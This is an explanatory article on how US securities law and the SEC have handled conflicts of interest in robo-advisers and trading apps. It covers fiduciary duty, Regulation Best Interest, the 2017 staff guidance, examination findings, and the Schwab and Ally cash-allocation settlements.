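# How US securities regulators have dealt with conflicts of interest in robo-advisers and predictive analytics

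## How US law treats an adviser's conflict of interest

A robo-adviser is a registered investment adviser that uses algorithms to give advice or manage accounts online, often with little human contact. The customer typically fills in a questionnaire about age, savings and risk tolerance, and software chooses a portfolio and rebalances it over time. Trading apps can look similar, but the firms behind them are usually broker-dealers, which execute trades for customers or trade on their own account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, supervises the two kinds of firm under different rules.

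Either kind of firm can earn more when its customers do something that does not suit them. In general law, a conflict of interest is an interest that might incline a firm to give advice that is not disinterested. Such conflicts were common in finance long before algorithms, but automation extends their reach. A single setting in a program applies to every account the program manages, whereas a human adviser with a bad incentive gives bad advice only to his own clients, one at a time. Since 2017 the SEC has responded with staff guidance for robo-advisers, enforcement cases, and a 2023 proposal that would have made firms eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts in their predictive technology. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the older law still applies.

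### The Advisers Act and the scalping case

The older law begins with the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the last of a series of statutes that Congress passed after the crash of 1929. According to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), the SEC had already studied the advisory business, and its report focused on the risk that an adviser who could gain more than his fee from his advice might let that interest influence it, knowingly or not. One leading adviser told the SEC that he would emphasize the subconscious influence.

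The Act's main prohibitions are in section 206, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Prohibited transactions by investment advisers* (2023). Section 206(1) forbids an adviser to employ any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" a client, and section 206(2) forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. The SEC must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind such as an intent to deceive, under section 206(1), but only negligence under section 206(2). In 1960 Congress added section 206(4), which lets the SEC write rules to prevent fraud. One of those rules requires registered advisers to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act.

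Section 206 does not mention conflicts of interest, and the Act does not define an adviser's fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to serve someone else's interest. The courts connected the section to both, most importantly in *Capital Gains*. The firm in that case mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year, and used it for a practice known as scalping. Six times between March and November 1960, it bought shares in a company, recommended them to subscribers shortly afterwards as a long-term investment, and sold its own shares at a profit when the price rose within a few days, without telling subscribers about these trades.

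The SEC wanted an injunction that would force the firm to disclose the practice. The district court refused because the SEC had shown neither an intent to injure clients nor any actual loss, and the court of appeals agreed by five votes to four. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that Congress had meant to "eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might incline an adviser, consciously or unconsciously, towards advice that was not disinterested, and that requiring proof of intent or injury would defeat that purpose.

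The Court reasoned that an adviser who trades on his own recommendation may pick a stock to profit from the brief price jump the recommendation will cause, when the subscriber is paying for a judgment about long-run growth. The subscriber is entitled to know about the adviser's own interest before deciding how far to trust the advice. The firm argued that its advice was honest because it believed what it wrote. The Court thought this was irrelevant because the practice could be abused, and neither the SEC nor a judge should have to work out an adviser's motives before requiring disclosure.

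That last step matters a good deal for software, because a portfolio program has no motives to examine and the engineers who wrote it may have had good ones. If the Court had decided *Capital Gains* the other way, a firm could have defended almost any automated conflict by arguing that its staff meant well. Instead, the SEC can ask whether the firm had an interest in the result and whether it told the client.

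The Court required advisers to disclose conflicts, not to eliminate them. Some advisers had testified before 1940 that any trading in the same securities as one's clients was a conflict that had to be eliminated, but the Court did not go that far. It also stressed that an injunction requiring disclosure was a mild remedy, and that suits for damages and criminal proceedings might require more proof. The phrase about eliminating "or at least" exposing conflicts therefore leaves advisers a choice, and most choose to disclose their conflicts and keep them.

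### What counts as disclosure and consent

For decades, advisers had to piece together the details of their fiduciary duty from cases and scattered releases. The SEC brought these together in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). Some commenters had asked for a rule, but the SEC kept to principles because, it said, advisers need room to apply the standard to very different services. It maintained that the interpretation created no new obligations. In a footnote, it confirmed that the interpretation applies to robo-advisers, for whom its staff had already issued guidance in 2017.

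The interpretation divides the fiduciary duty into two parts. Under the duty of care, an adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and a reasonable investigation of the investment. It must also seek the best available execution when it chooses the broker, and monitor the account as often as the agreed relationship requires. Cost is one of many factors. An adviser may recommend a more expensive fund if it reasonably concludes that other features outweigh the price, but it cannot satisfy the duty by picking the cheapest product without further analysis.

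The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to place its own interest ahead of the client's. The SEC's 2018 draft required advisers to put the client's interest "first", and an industry group objected that this was a different and stricter test. The SEC then changed the wording to forbid advisers from subordinating the client's interest to their own, which allows a firm to profit alongside its client.

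To meet the duty, an adviser must eliminate each conflict or disclose it fully and fairly, in enough detail that the client can understand it and decide whether to consent. Stating only that the firm has "conflicts" is not specific enough. Saying that the firm "may" have a conflict is often inadequate too, because it can hide a conflict that already exists. The SEC cited its case against the Robare Group, an adviser that told clients it might receive a certain kind of compensation when the arrangement for paying it was already in place. "May" is also inadequate when a conflict affects some clients and the firm does not specify which, or when it introduces a list of every conceivable conflict that obscures the real ones. An adviser can use "may" for a conflict that does not yet exist but reasonably might.

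To obtain a client's consent to a conflict, an adviser must disclose it in a way that enables the client to understand it, but need not establish that any particular client did. The client can consent implicitly, without signing anything, by opening an account or keeping one after receiving the firm's brochure, which advisers prepare on an SEC form called Form ADV. This is convenient for robo-advisers, because a customer can receive the brochure and fund an account without speaking to anyone. But an adviser cannot infer consent if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that the client did not understand the nature and significance of the conflict.

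Disclosure has two further limits. First, a client cannot waive the fiduciary duty as a whole, so a contract accepting all conflicts in advance does not release the adviser from that duty. Second, disclosure with consent resolves the conflict itself, but the advice must still be in the client's best interest. For example, a robo-adviser that fully discloses that it earns more from one fund than from another still breaches its duty if it chooses the higher-paying fund when that fund is wrong for the client.

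Some conflicts may be too complex or extensive to explain in terms that are both specific enough to be accurate and simple enough for a retail client to understand. With others, it may be hard to convey how large the effect is. In those cases, the SEC says, the adviser should either eliminate the conflict or mitigate it and disclose what remains. Mitigating it means changing the adviser's practices until the remaining conflict is small or simple enough for the client to understand and accept.

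How often this happens is disputed. The asset manager Allianz told the SEC that it had never met a conflict it could not fully disclose, while the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, agreed with the SEC's draft that advisers should not be able to infer consent in such cases. The SEC cut the draft's general statement about inferring consent but kept the duty to eliminate or mitigate such conflicts. Allianz's experience is limited evidence, because a firm that makes disclosures is poorly placed to judge what its clients understood. But the SEC did not name any conflict that fails the test, so a firm that wants to know whether its own algorithm creates such a conflict has a principle to apply but no worked example.

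### Broker-dealers and the recommendation

Broker-dealers are subject to a different standard, Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in June 2019 alongside the fiduciary interpretation. Firms had to comply from June 30, 2020. The SEC considered holding brokers to the advisers' standard but chose not to. As Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Issues Interpretive Release* (2019) notes, the SEC stressed that the new standard is not a fiduciary one, and the regulation gives customers no new right to sue.

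When a broker-dealer recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest requires it to act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interest ahead. Under the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the government's online edition of the rule, the firm must disclose in writing the material facts about the relationship and its conflicts. It must use reasonable care in making recommendations, including checking that a series of trades is not excessive when taken together. It must also keep written policies on conflicts and on compliance generally.

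The conflict policies are where the rule is most detailed, and where it fits software least well. A firm must disclose or eliminate every conflict associated with its recommendations. It must go further and mitigate a conflict that gives a "natural person" working for the firm an incentive to put the firm's interest, or his own, ahead of the customer's. The obvious target is a salesman on commission. If an algorithm makes the recommendation, there may be no such person, and this particular duty to mitigate may have nothing to attach to, even though the firm's own incentive is as strong as ever. (A product manager whose bonus rises with trading volume might bring the duty back in, though the wording fits a salesman better.)

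The rule does regulate the firm's own arrangements for two kinds of conflict. A firm that recommends only from a limited menu, such as its own funds, must disclose the limit and prevent it from leading to recommendations that put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. A firm must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to sales of specific securities, or specific types of securities, within a limited period.

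All of this applies only if there was a recommendation, a term the regulation does not define. The SEC carried over an older test that depends on the facts. Two of its factors, which an SEC commissioner quoted in a 2021 speech (SEC, 2021), are whether a communication "reasonably could be viewed as a call to action" and whether it would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a firm tailors a message to a specific customer or targeted group, the more likely the message is to be a recommendation, as ThinkAdvisor (2019) reported from the SEC's release.

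A phone notification that uses a customer's past trades to tell her a certain stock would suit her account is very probably a recommendation. A list of the day's biggest price movements, sent to every customer, probably is not, although it may set off far more trading. The test for a recommendation was designed for conversations between a broker and a customer, where the danger came from personal advice. On an app, an untailored message can also do harm because millions of people receive it.

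Regulation Best Interest does not cover self-directed or unsolicited transactions. According to an overview by the Insured Retirement Institute (2022), a trade association, this holds even if the customer also received a separate recommendation from the same firm. The SEC staff's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020) addresses a related case, in which a customer receives a recommendation at one firm and trades at another. The firm that made the recommendation must comply with the rule even if the customer never trades there. The rule applies to the other firm only if that firm also made a recommendation.

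The same screen can carry quite different duties depending on whether an adviser or a broker-dealer runs it. An adviser's duty applies to the entire relationship, according to an SEC staff bulletin on the duty of care, while a broker-dealer's best interest obligation applies only when it makes a recommendation. If a robo-adviser nudges a client towards more trading, the client can invoke the adviser's duty, but a customer of a trading app must first show that the nudge was a recommendation. General prohibitions on fraud still bind the broker, but they are less suited to a prompt that contains no false statement.

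### Where a firm's interest enters an automated system

The statutes and rules describe conflicts in terms of incentives, meaning who earns what and when. When the adviser is a program, one also has to ask which parts of it the incentive affects. A simple automated adviser has five parts: an objective, which is a formula for scoring possible portfolios; constraints that every portfolio must satisfy; a menu of products to choose from; data from which it estimates returns and risks; and an interface that shows the customer the result. The firm's interest can influence any of these parts, and influencing just one can be enough to make the system favor the firm.

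A conflict of interest can be built into a tool's objective. An adviser that charges a percentage of assets gains when a client moves money in, which may conflict with the client's interest in leaving it in a workplace retirement plan. The SEC's 2023 proposed rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, gives this as an example of a conflict inherent in the business. If the firm builds a tool that decides which message each client sees, and scores it by dollars transferred, the tool will favor whatever wording moves the most money, whether or not the move helps the client. The people who chose that objective did so deliberately, but they probably called it "growth" or "engagement" and may not have noticed the conflict.

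Conflicts built into constraints are easier to spot, at least from inside the firm. A firm might require every portfolio to hold at least 8% in cash, deposited at an affiliated bank that lends the money out and keeps a margin of two percentage points. The bank would earn $16 a year on the $800 of cash in a $10,000 account, which few customers would miss, and $16 million a year across a million such accounts. The optimizer itself can be entirely neutral and find the best portfolio that meets the requirement, because the firm's interest is reflected in the minimum, which a person set beforehand. That choice is deliberate, even if the firm also has a good reason for holding some cash.

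A limited menu creates a similar conflict. If a program can choose only among the firm's own funds, it may rank them fairly, but the firm will collect the fund fees whichever one comes first. Here too, someone decided what the program could choose from. Of the five conflicts, this is the most familiar in law. The fiduciary interpretation calls for disclosure when a firm registered as both adviser and broker limits its advice to a menu of certain products offered through an affiliate, and Regulation Best Interest has a separate provision for limited menus.

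Conflicts can most easily arise unintentionally through data. Suppose a firm trains a recommendation model on ten years of its brokers' sales, and the brokers earned higher commissions on in-house products. The model will reproduce the brokers' preference for those products, even though no line of code favors them. The engineers may not know about the commissions, which may have ended years ago. The SEC evidently had this possibility in mind in 2023, because one alternative it considered was to exempt technologies that use large datasets when the firm has no reason to believe the dataset favors its interests.

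A conflict of interest can shape an interface with or without anyone intending it. A designer at a broker that earns more when customers trade more may deliberately make the "trade" button large and the "cancel" link small. But firms also test versions of a screen against each other and keep whichever scores best. If the score is the number of trades, a firm can end up with a design that encourages excessive trading even though nobody set out to create one.

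An adviser's liability can depend on whether a conflict was deliberate or unnoticed. A firm that sets a cash floor or restricts a menu knows the facts it has to disclose, and if it hides them the SEC may be able to prove scienter under section 206(1). A firm whose model picked up a bias from old sales records has probably not violated that section, but it may still be liable under section 206(2) if a careful adviser would have found the problem. It is hard to say how careful an adviser must be. *Capital Gains* covers unconscious bias in an adviser, and the 2019 interpretation repeats the phrase, but an adviser cannot disclose a conflict it has not found, and the interpretation sets out no procedure for searching a model. The 2023 proposal would have required firms to look for conflicts in their technology, partly through testing, though it defined a conflict in its own way.

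## The 2017 SEC staff guidance on robo-advisers

On February 23, 2017, the SEC's Division of Investment Management, the office responsible for advisers and funds, published IM Guidance Update 2017-02, "Robo-Advisers". The research firm Cerulli Associates estimated that robo-advisers had attracted about $83 billion by the end of 2016 and expected the figure to reach about $385 billion by the end of 2021, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance*. The SEC had included a panel on robo-advisers in its November 2016 public forum on financial technology, and in January 2017 its examiners put these firms on their annual list of priorities for the first time.

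The staff took the position that a robo-adviser owes its clients the same duties as any other registered adviser. The guidance covers three subjects that automation complicates: what the firm tells clients, how it learns enough about them to give suitable advice, and how it checks its own software. The full text and endnotes are in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), the law firm Morgan Lewis's collection of documents on digital advice.

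### What clients should learn about the algorithm

A client who signs up on a phone may have only the electronic disclosures to rely on. The staff listed ten kinds of information that a robo-adviser should consider providing.

Four of the disclosures concern the algorithm itself. The firm should state that an algorithm manages the account and describe the algorithm's function, assumptions and risks. If the program relies on modern portfolio theory, for example, which balances expected return against risk, the firm should explain the theory's assumptions and limitations. It should also tell clients that the program might rebalance their accounts without regard to market conditions, or more often than they expect, and that it might not respond to a prolonged change in the market.

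Under the guidance, the firm should also explain when its employees would override the algorithm, for example by halting trading in a stressed market. It should explain how closely they supervise client accounts, since they may oversee the algorithm without monitoring each client's portfolio. It should describe the role of any outside company that develops, manages or owns the algorithm. It should also tell the client what fees and other costs she will bear, how the firm uses her answers, and how and when she should update them.

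The staff also warned firms against overstating their services. A robo-adviser should not imply that it provides a full financial plan if it ignores the client's debts and taxes, or that tax-loss harvesting (selling investments at a loss to reduce a tax bill) amounts to comprehensive tax advice. It also should not imply that it considers clients' other accounts if it uses only their questionnaire answers.

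The staff suggested showing key disclosures before sign-up, emphasizing them with pop-up boxes, and adapting them for mobile screens. An endnote cites the "buried facts" doctrine, under which a court can treat a disclosure as misleading if it hides the important part in a footnote or appendix.

Lawyers at Morgan Lewis objected to the emphasis on algorithms. They argued that traditional advisers also rely on software, so disclosure should depend on whether an algorithm is material to the adviser's decisions. They have a point about the first item on the list, because a client learns very little from being told only that "an algorithm" manages her money. The items on limitations and overrides are more useful, since she can learn from them what to expect if the market falls sharply.

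### Questionnaires and suitable advice

The staff had observed that robo-advisers used very different amounts of information to judge what suits a client. Some generated a portfolio from age, income and financial goals, while others also asked about living expenses, risk tolerance or how long the client planned to invest. Some questionnaires gave clients no way to add context, and a firm might have nobody available to ask the client follow-up questions.

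The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions to clients elicit enough information, whether clients can understand them, and how to handle conflicting answers. One endnote describes a client who asks for a conservative strategy but wants to invest mainly in high-yield bonds. A human adviser would presumably ask what the client meant. The staff proposed that software either alert the client to the inconsistency or flag it for someone at the firm to review.

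Many robo-advisers also let clients reject the recommended portfolio, for instance by moving a slider towards more risk. The staff thought a firm should consider explaining, perhaps in a pop-up box, why it believes a portfolio other than the client's choice may be more appropriate.

The guidance sets no minimum number of questions. An InvestmentNews opinion piece, *Fiduciary double standard gives robos a free ride*, complained that the SEC had lowered its standard, and that human advisers would claim the same privilege if a robo-adviser could meet its duty of care with 10 or 12 questions. This overstates what the staff conceded, because they asked whether the answers were sufficient and did not approve short questionnaires as such. But they also described the three-factor questionnaires without criticizing them, and a firm could not tell from the guidance whether its own questionnaire asked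 too little.

### Testing and monitoring the program

The compliance rule under section 206(4) already required every registered adviser to keep written policies and review them annually. The staff suggested that robo-advisers consider adding policies on developing, testing and backtesting their code (running it on historical data), and on monitoring it in use. Under such policies, a firm would test the code before launch and periodically afterwards, check that it performs as the firm has represented, and make sure that changes do not harm client accounts.

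Other policies would cover the adequacy of the questionnaire, oversight of outside developers, cybersecurity, protection of client accounts, and social media marketing, including payments to bloggers. The guidance also suggests that firms consider telling clients about code changes that may materially affect their portfolios.

The staff cited AXA Rosenberg as an example of a failure. The group's two affiliated advisers managed money with a quantitative model. In a settled case in 2011, the SEC found that they had concealed a material error in the model and delayed fixing it. It also found that one of them had failed to adopt policies reasonably designed to ensure that the model performed as represented.

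Testing of this kind is well suited to finding mistakes but much less suited to finding disloyalty, because a program that holds too much cash for the benefit of an affiliated bank may be doing exactly what its owner intended and described. The item on modifications comes closest to covering this problem, since a firm that raised the cash minimum would have to ask whether the change hurt clients. But it applies only to changes, so it would not cover a minimum that was there from the beginning.

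### How little the guidance contains on conflicts

The guidance's main text is eight pages long and mentions conflicts of interest twice. The first mention restates the general law that disclosures must be specific enough for a client to understand the adviser's "business practices and conflicts of interests". The second is in the item on outside developers, where the staff recommended "an explanation of any conflicts of interest such an arrangement may create". An endnote quotes the SEC's 2003 release on compliance programs, which said that each adviser "should first identify conflicts and other compliance factors creating risk exposure".

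The staff illustrated the second mention with a developer that offers its algorithm to the robo-adviser at a discount. The algorithm then directs clients into products that pay the developer a fee. This is a good example of how a financial interest can enter a program, but the interest belongs to the developer. The guidance has no example of a robo-adviser profiting from its own algorithm, whether by selecting its own funds or sending clients' cash to its own bank.

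Advisers already had to disclose such conflicts under their fiduciary duty and on Form ADV, and the staff presented their list as an addition to "other required information". The staff may therefore have seen no need to repeat existing law. Still, a firm could have followed every suggestion and tested its code thoroughly without checking whether it favored the firm.

The SEC was more direct with customers. Its Office of Investor Education and Advocacy published an investor bulletin on robo-advisers the same day, and the SEC announced it together with the guidance. The bulletin covers human contact, investment approach and fees. It also encourages investors to ask questions that the guidance for firms left out about how a robo-adviser earns its money, including whether someone pays it to offer particular products and whether it offers only affiliated ones, such as mutual funds that it sponsors.

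In a redacted information request from September 2017, which Morgan Lewis included in its collection, examiners also told advisers to list every proprietary or affiliated product they used or recommended and how much they and their affiliates earned from it. A separate item covered payments connected with other companies' products. The examiners also wanted the formula behind each client's risk rating, a description of recent changes to the code, and a list of software projects that did not involve the compliance department. They asked whether the platform used machine learning or "gamification", and the purpose of any gamification. The request was much more probing than the guidance, but only firms under examination had to answer it.

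### The legal weight of staff guidance

The guidance closes with a notice that it is "not a rule, regulation or statement of the Securities and Exchange Commission", and that the Commission "has neither approved nor disapproved its content". The Commission here means the agency's appointed members, who adopt rules by vote, usually after publishing a draft for public comment. Staff opinions cannot create obligations, so a firm cannot violate the guidance. The guidance therefore introduces many of its suggestions as things a robo-adviser "may wish to consider".

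Robo-advisers must follow the underlying law, but the staff guidance itself is not binding. If a firm misleads clients about how often it rebalances their accounts, the SEC can bring a case under section 206 whether or not the staff ever mentioned rebalancing. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote that failing to address one of the staff's points should not in itself count as a breach of fiduciary duty. But it expected examiners to build the recommendations into their reviews, and suggested that advisers record which ones they had adopted and why the others did not apply.

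The staff's advice to test code is sensible, and it can influence firms even though it is voluntary. An examiner may ask an adviser why it never tests its code. An adviser that had read the guidance and ignored it would also find it harder to argue, in a negligence case under section 206(2), that nobody could have expected it to run such tests.

### Can a robo-adviser be a fiduciary?

In the guidance, SEC staff also took a side in a debate, begun before 2017, over how fiduciary duty applies to robo-advisers. SEC Commissioner Kara Stein had asked an audience what a fiduciary duty would "even look like or mean for a robo advisor", according to Financial Planning's *Regulators May Put Robo Firms Under Fiduciary Microscope*. She thought that "a robotic entity" did not fit easily with the traditional idea of a fiduciary, and wondered whether the law needed revision.

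The duty falls on the registered firm, so nobody has to decide whether software can be loyal. It is harder to decide whether a firm can fulfil its duty when a program does nearly all of the advising.

Melanie Fein, a securities lawyer in Washington, reviewed the user agreements of three leading firms in her June 2015 paper, *Robo-Advisors*. She concluded that robo-advisers do not provide personal investment advice, meet a high standard of care, or act in the client's best interest. She was responding to the Department of Labor, which had promoted robo-advisers as an option for retirement savers. The asset manager Federated Investors commissioned the paper, as Retirement Income Journal's *Industry-sponsored legal study attacks ‘robo-advisors’* pointed out.

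Federated sponsored the paper, which is a reason to read it carefully, though anyone can check user agreements. The method is a bigger limitation. Three contracts are a small sample, and contracts mostly record what a firm's lawyers were willing to promise, so they cannot establish whether the portfolios suited the clients. Contracts are better evidence about conflicts of interest, because firms have good reason to describe them there.

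Fein narrowed her claim two years later in papers she presented at Oxford. She accepted that robo-advisers are fiduciaries in the sense that they are registered and owe a duty of loyalty. But in a passage quoted in Financial Planning's *Fiduciary fail?*, she wrote that this duty "does not ensure the advice given by them will be untainted by conflicts". The retirement-plan association NAPA reported that she wanted regulators to apply the prudent investor standard, a stricter test of care, and to let only advisers who met it advertise "best interest fiduciary advice". Her proposal for a different law may be a good one, but plenty of human advisers might also fail the test, and failing it would not mean a robo-adviser had breached the Advisers Act.

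The most careful reply came from Megan Ji, then a law student at Columbia. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (Ji, 2017) judged robo-advisers by the standard the SEC actually enforced against human advisers. The SEC requires no credentials of advisers and leaves clients to judge their competence. Lawyers look for the details of suitability in a rule that the SEC proposed in 1994 and then abandoned. The SEC rarely brings suitability cases, and those it does bring involve serious misconduct, such as borrowing to buy speculative stocks for clients with conservative goals. It generally pursues poor trade execution only when the adviser benefited from it. Ji argued that if human advisers can satisfy such a light duty of care, nothing in the structure of a robo-adviser prevents it from doing so.

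Ji found that, under the duty of loyalty, the SEC does not excuse an adviser for failing to disclose a conflict, even if the adviser acted in good faith, took internal precautions, or never acted on the conflict. She concluded that regulators were focusing on the wrong duty and should focus on loyalty, because "algorithms can be programmed to reflect a firm's existing conflicts of interest". She proposed a two-part rule to make those conflicts more transparent.

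Her argument about care shows that the standard was low, which should not reassure clients whose questionnaires missed something important. It also covers enforcement only up to 2017, before the SEC restated the duty of care in its 2019 interpretation. Her argument about loyalty has held up better. The SEC's 2022 order against Schwab, over cash in its robo-adviser's portfolios, concerned this kind of firm-level interest.

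Disclosure works best when the conflict comes from an explicit instruction. If someone programs the system to choose the in-house fund whenever two funds score equally, the firm knows about the preference and can describe it. Disclosure works less well when the firm's interest influenced earlier design decisions, such as which asset classes to include or what the default portfolio should be, because the firm may not have noticed that influence.

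Morgan Lewis' *The Evolution of Advice* (2016) defended the industry. The law firm represented Betterment, a large robo-adviser, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Can a Robot Be a Fiduciary?* (2017), so this side of the debate also had a paying client. The paper argued that digital advice eliminates "representative-level conflicts" because it leaves little or no role for a salesperson on incentive pay. ThinkAdvisor's *Are Robo-Advisors Really Better Fiduciaries Than RIAs?* (2016) contrasted this claim with Fein's findings and questioned whether it addressed firm-level conflicts.

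Removing the salesperson helps clients whose adviser would otherwise have earned a commission, but the firm still has a conflict of interest because it keeps whatever it earns from its own products. Duffy and Parrish, in *You Say Fiduciary, I Say Binary*, describe platforms that turn a client's data into advice with little or no human involvement. On such a platform, no human adviser can stop the firm's incentives from influencing the advice. Suppose a traditional firm has 100 advisers and pays one of them a bonus for selling a certain fund. The firm can spot the problem by comparing his sales with everyone else's. If the firm builds the same preference into a program, it affects every client, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

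One advantage of automation is that a firm can correct every account by changing the program once, but someone has to find the problem first. *Are regulators equipped to monitor robo-advisers as fiduciaries?* (InvestmentNews, 2017) reported on a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Law and Economics that doubted regulators had the tools to find such problems. The paper called for new procedures to assess both the algorithms and the data on products and consumers that feed into them.

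### What examiners had found by 2021

On November 9, 2021, the SEC's Division of Examinations publicly summarized the examinations that had begun with requests like the one from September 2017. It did so in a risk alert, a staff notice about common compliance problems, which it announced in the SEC's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). The examiners had concentrated on whether robo-advisers made clear and adequate disclosures about their services and past performance, and whether they acted in their clients' best interests.

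The staff chose firms that differed in business model, type of client, size and basis for SEC registration, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The SEC Declares “You All Fail”* (2021). Some advised retail investors or employers' retirement plans, and others sold or licensed their platforms to third parties.

Nearly all of the robo-advisers examined received a deficiency letter, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021). Such a letter lists the problems examiners found and asks the firm to correct them, but imposes no penalty. Examinations of ordinary advisers often end with one too. Because the staff picked the firms for variety, the result is not a reliable estimate of the industry's failure rate, but it does suggest that the problems were not confined to one kind of business.

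The deficiencies were mainly in compliance programs, portfolio management (including fiduciary obligations), and marketing, according to Sidley's *SEC Identifies Deficiencies From Its Electronic Investment Advice Initiative* (2021). Many advisers had no policies specific to automated advice. For example, according to CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*, some did not assess whether their algorithms were working as intended or check that rebalancing happened as they had disclosed, and others had no policy for protecting clients' passwords.

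These gaps closely match the 2017 guidance's suggestions on testing, monitoring and account protection. The staff cited the guidance in the alert, and a firm that had followed it would have avoided several of the criticisms. Some of the firms may have opened after 2017 or never read the guidance. Its suggestions had still not become normal practice, and examiners had to rely on the compliance rule, which, unlike the guidance, binds advisers.

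An SEC rule lets small advisers register with the SEC instead of the states if they give advice almost exclusively through an interactive website. According to Sidley, the alert also found that nearly half of the examined firms that claimed this exemption were ineligible for it. A firm that misjudged which regulator it should register with probably did not look carefully for conflicts of interest in its software.

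The 2017 guidance appears to still stand as of late 2026. The release announcing it was still on the SEC's website in August 2026, and the June 2025 withdrawal applied to proposed rules, not staff guidance. But an old web page is fairly weak evidence of the staff's current views, and the staff warned in the guidance that later rules or staff positions may supersede it.

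## Robo-advisers that kept clients' money in cash

Two SEC settlements involved robo-advisers that required clients to keep some of their money in cash. Three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab settled in June 2022, and Ally Invest Advisors settled in March 2026. Both firms offered accounts with no advisory fee and made money from clients' cash instead. Neither admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

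### Schwab Intelligent Portfolios

Schwab, a brokerage and banking group, introduced its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in 2015. The program matches each client with a portfolio of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) and cash. The research firm Morningstar (2025) put the cash at 6% to 30% of the account, depending on the portfolio's level of risk.

Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid to clients. The SEC found that Schwab had set the cash levels in advance to guarantee the bank a certain amount of revenue.

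Schwab told clients in its mandatory disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 that the amount of cash was the result of a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and that the robo-adviser would seek "optimal return[s]", according to the SEC's press release on the case, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said that the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

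According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would cause clients to make less money while taking the same amount of risk. Many clients accept lower returns in exchange for less risk, but lower returns at the same risk are a bad deal unless the client saves enough on fees to make up for them. A portfolio can earn less without being safer if the firm holds a lot of cash and takes more risk with the other assets. The loss is likely but not certain, because cash lowers returns only when the other assets outperform it.

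Schwab had been more candid at first. RIABiz's *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30-basis-point fee* quotes an early brochure in which Schwab acknowledged "a conflict of interest in setting the parameters for the sweep allocation", the share of the account that went to the bank. Schwab added that in most strategies this led to more cash than a similar managed account would hold. It later rewrote the brochure. In the early version, Schwab disclosed both the conflict and its effect on clients' portfolios, which is close to what full and fair disclosure requires, so it was evidently able to explain the conflict.

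The three subsidiaries agreed to pay about $187 million to harmed clients. About $52 million of this was disgorgement (giving up improper gains) plus interest, and $135 million was a civil penalty. The SEC also censured the firms and ordered them not to violate the Advisers Act's antifraud provisions again. They had to hire an independent consultant to review their policies on the robo-adviser's disclosures, advertising and marketing. The consultant's job, as the SEC described it, did not include reviewing how much cash the portfolios held.

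Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in Northern California dismissed clients' class action over the same product, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022). Schwab continued to defend the service, writing in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* that it had "delivered strong performance aligned with each portfolio's risk profile and asset allocation".

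### Ally Invest's 30% cash accounts

Ally Invest Advisors belongs to Ally Financial and has an affiliated broker-dealer and bank. Its business is much smaller than Schwab's. In August 2025 it reported 79,943 advisory clients and $1.389 billion under management. The facts of its case come from the SEC's order of March 23, 2026, *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026).

In September 2019, Ally began offering "Cash-Enhanced" robo-adviser accounts with no advisory fee, partly to attract novice investors. It kept 30% of every such account in cash and invested the other 70% in securities. Until September 2022, this was the account it recommended by default to anyone opening a new robo-adviser account. (Morningstar was still describing it as the default in January 2025, so the practice may have lasted longer than the order records.)

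An outside clearing broker, a firm that holds customers' assets and settles their trades, held the clients' cash. It deposited the cash at several banks, including Ally's affiliated bank, which lent it out. The banks paid interest to the clearing broker, which passed part of it to Ally's affiliated broker-dealer as a rebate. The Ally group therefore earned money from both the rebate and its bank's lending. A client who looked up where her cash was held would have found an unaffiliated clearing broker.

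The SEC found that the rebate replaced at least some of the revenue Ally lost by charging no advisory fee, and that Ally chose the 30% figure partly for this reason. Ally advertised the cash as a buffer against risk in the rest of the portfolio, but until August 2025 it did not adequately disclose its financial reason for holding 30% in cash or the conflict of interest.

The SEC also objected to how Ally described its investment method. From September 2019 to October 2022, Ally's Form ADV brochure stated that its "portfolio management services are based on Modern Portfolio Theory". Ally applied the theory only to the 70% in securities. It held the other 30% in cash for every client in these accounts, although according to Morningstar it sorted clients into five risk profiles, from conservative to aggressive growth. A client could reasonably have assumed that the theory also determined how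 much cash she held. In 2017, SEC staff had encouraged robo-advisers to explain the theory behind their algorithms. Ally's statement shows that a firm can name the theory and still mislead clients about how it chose a large part of their portfolio.

The SEC concluded that Ally had "willfully" violated section 206(2), which a firm can violate through negligence alone. "Willfully" here means that a firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026), the SEC charged no individuals and brought no charge over Ally's compliance policies.

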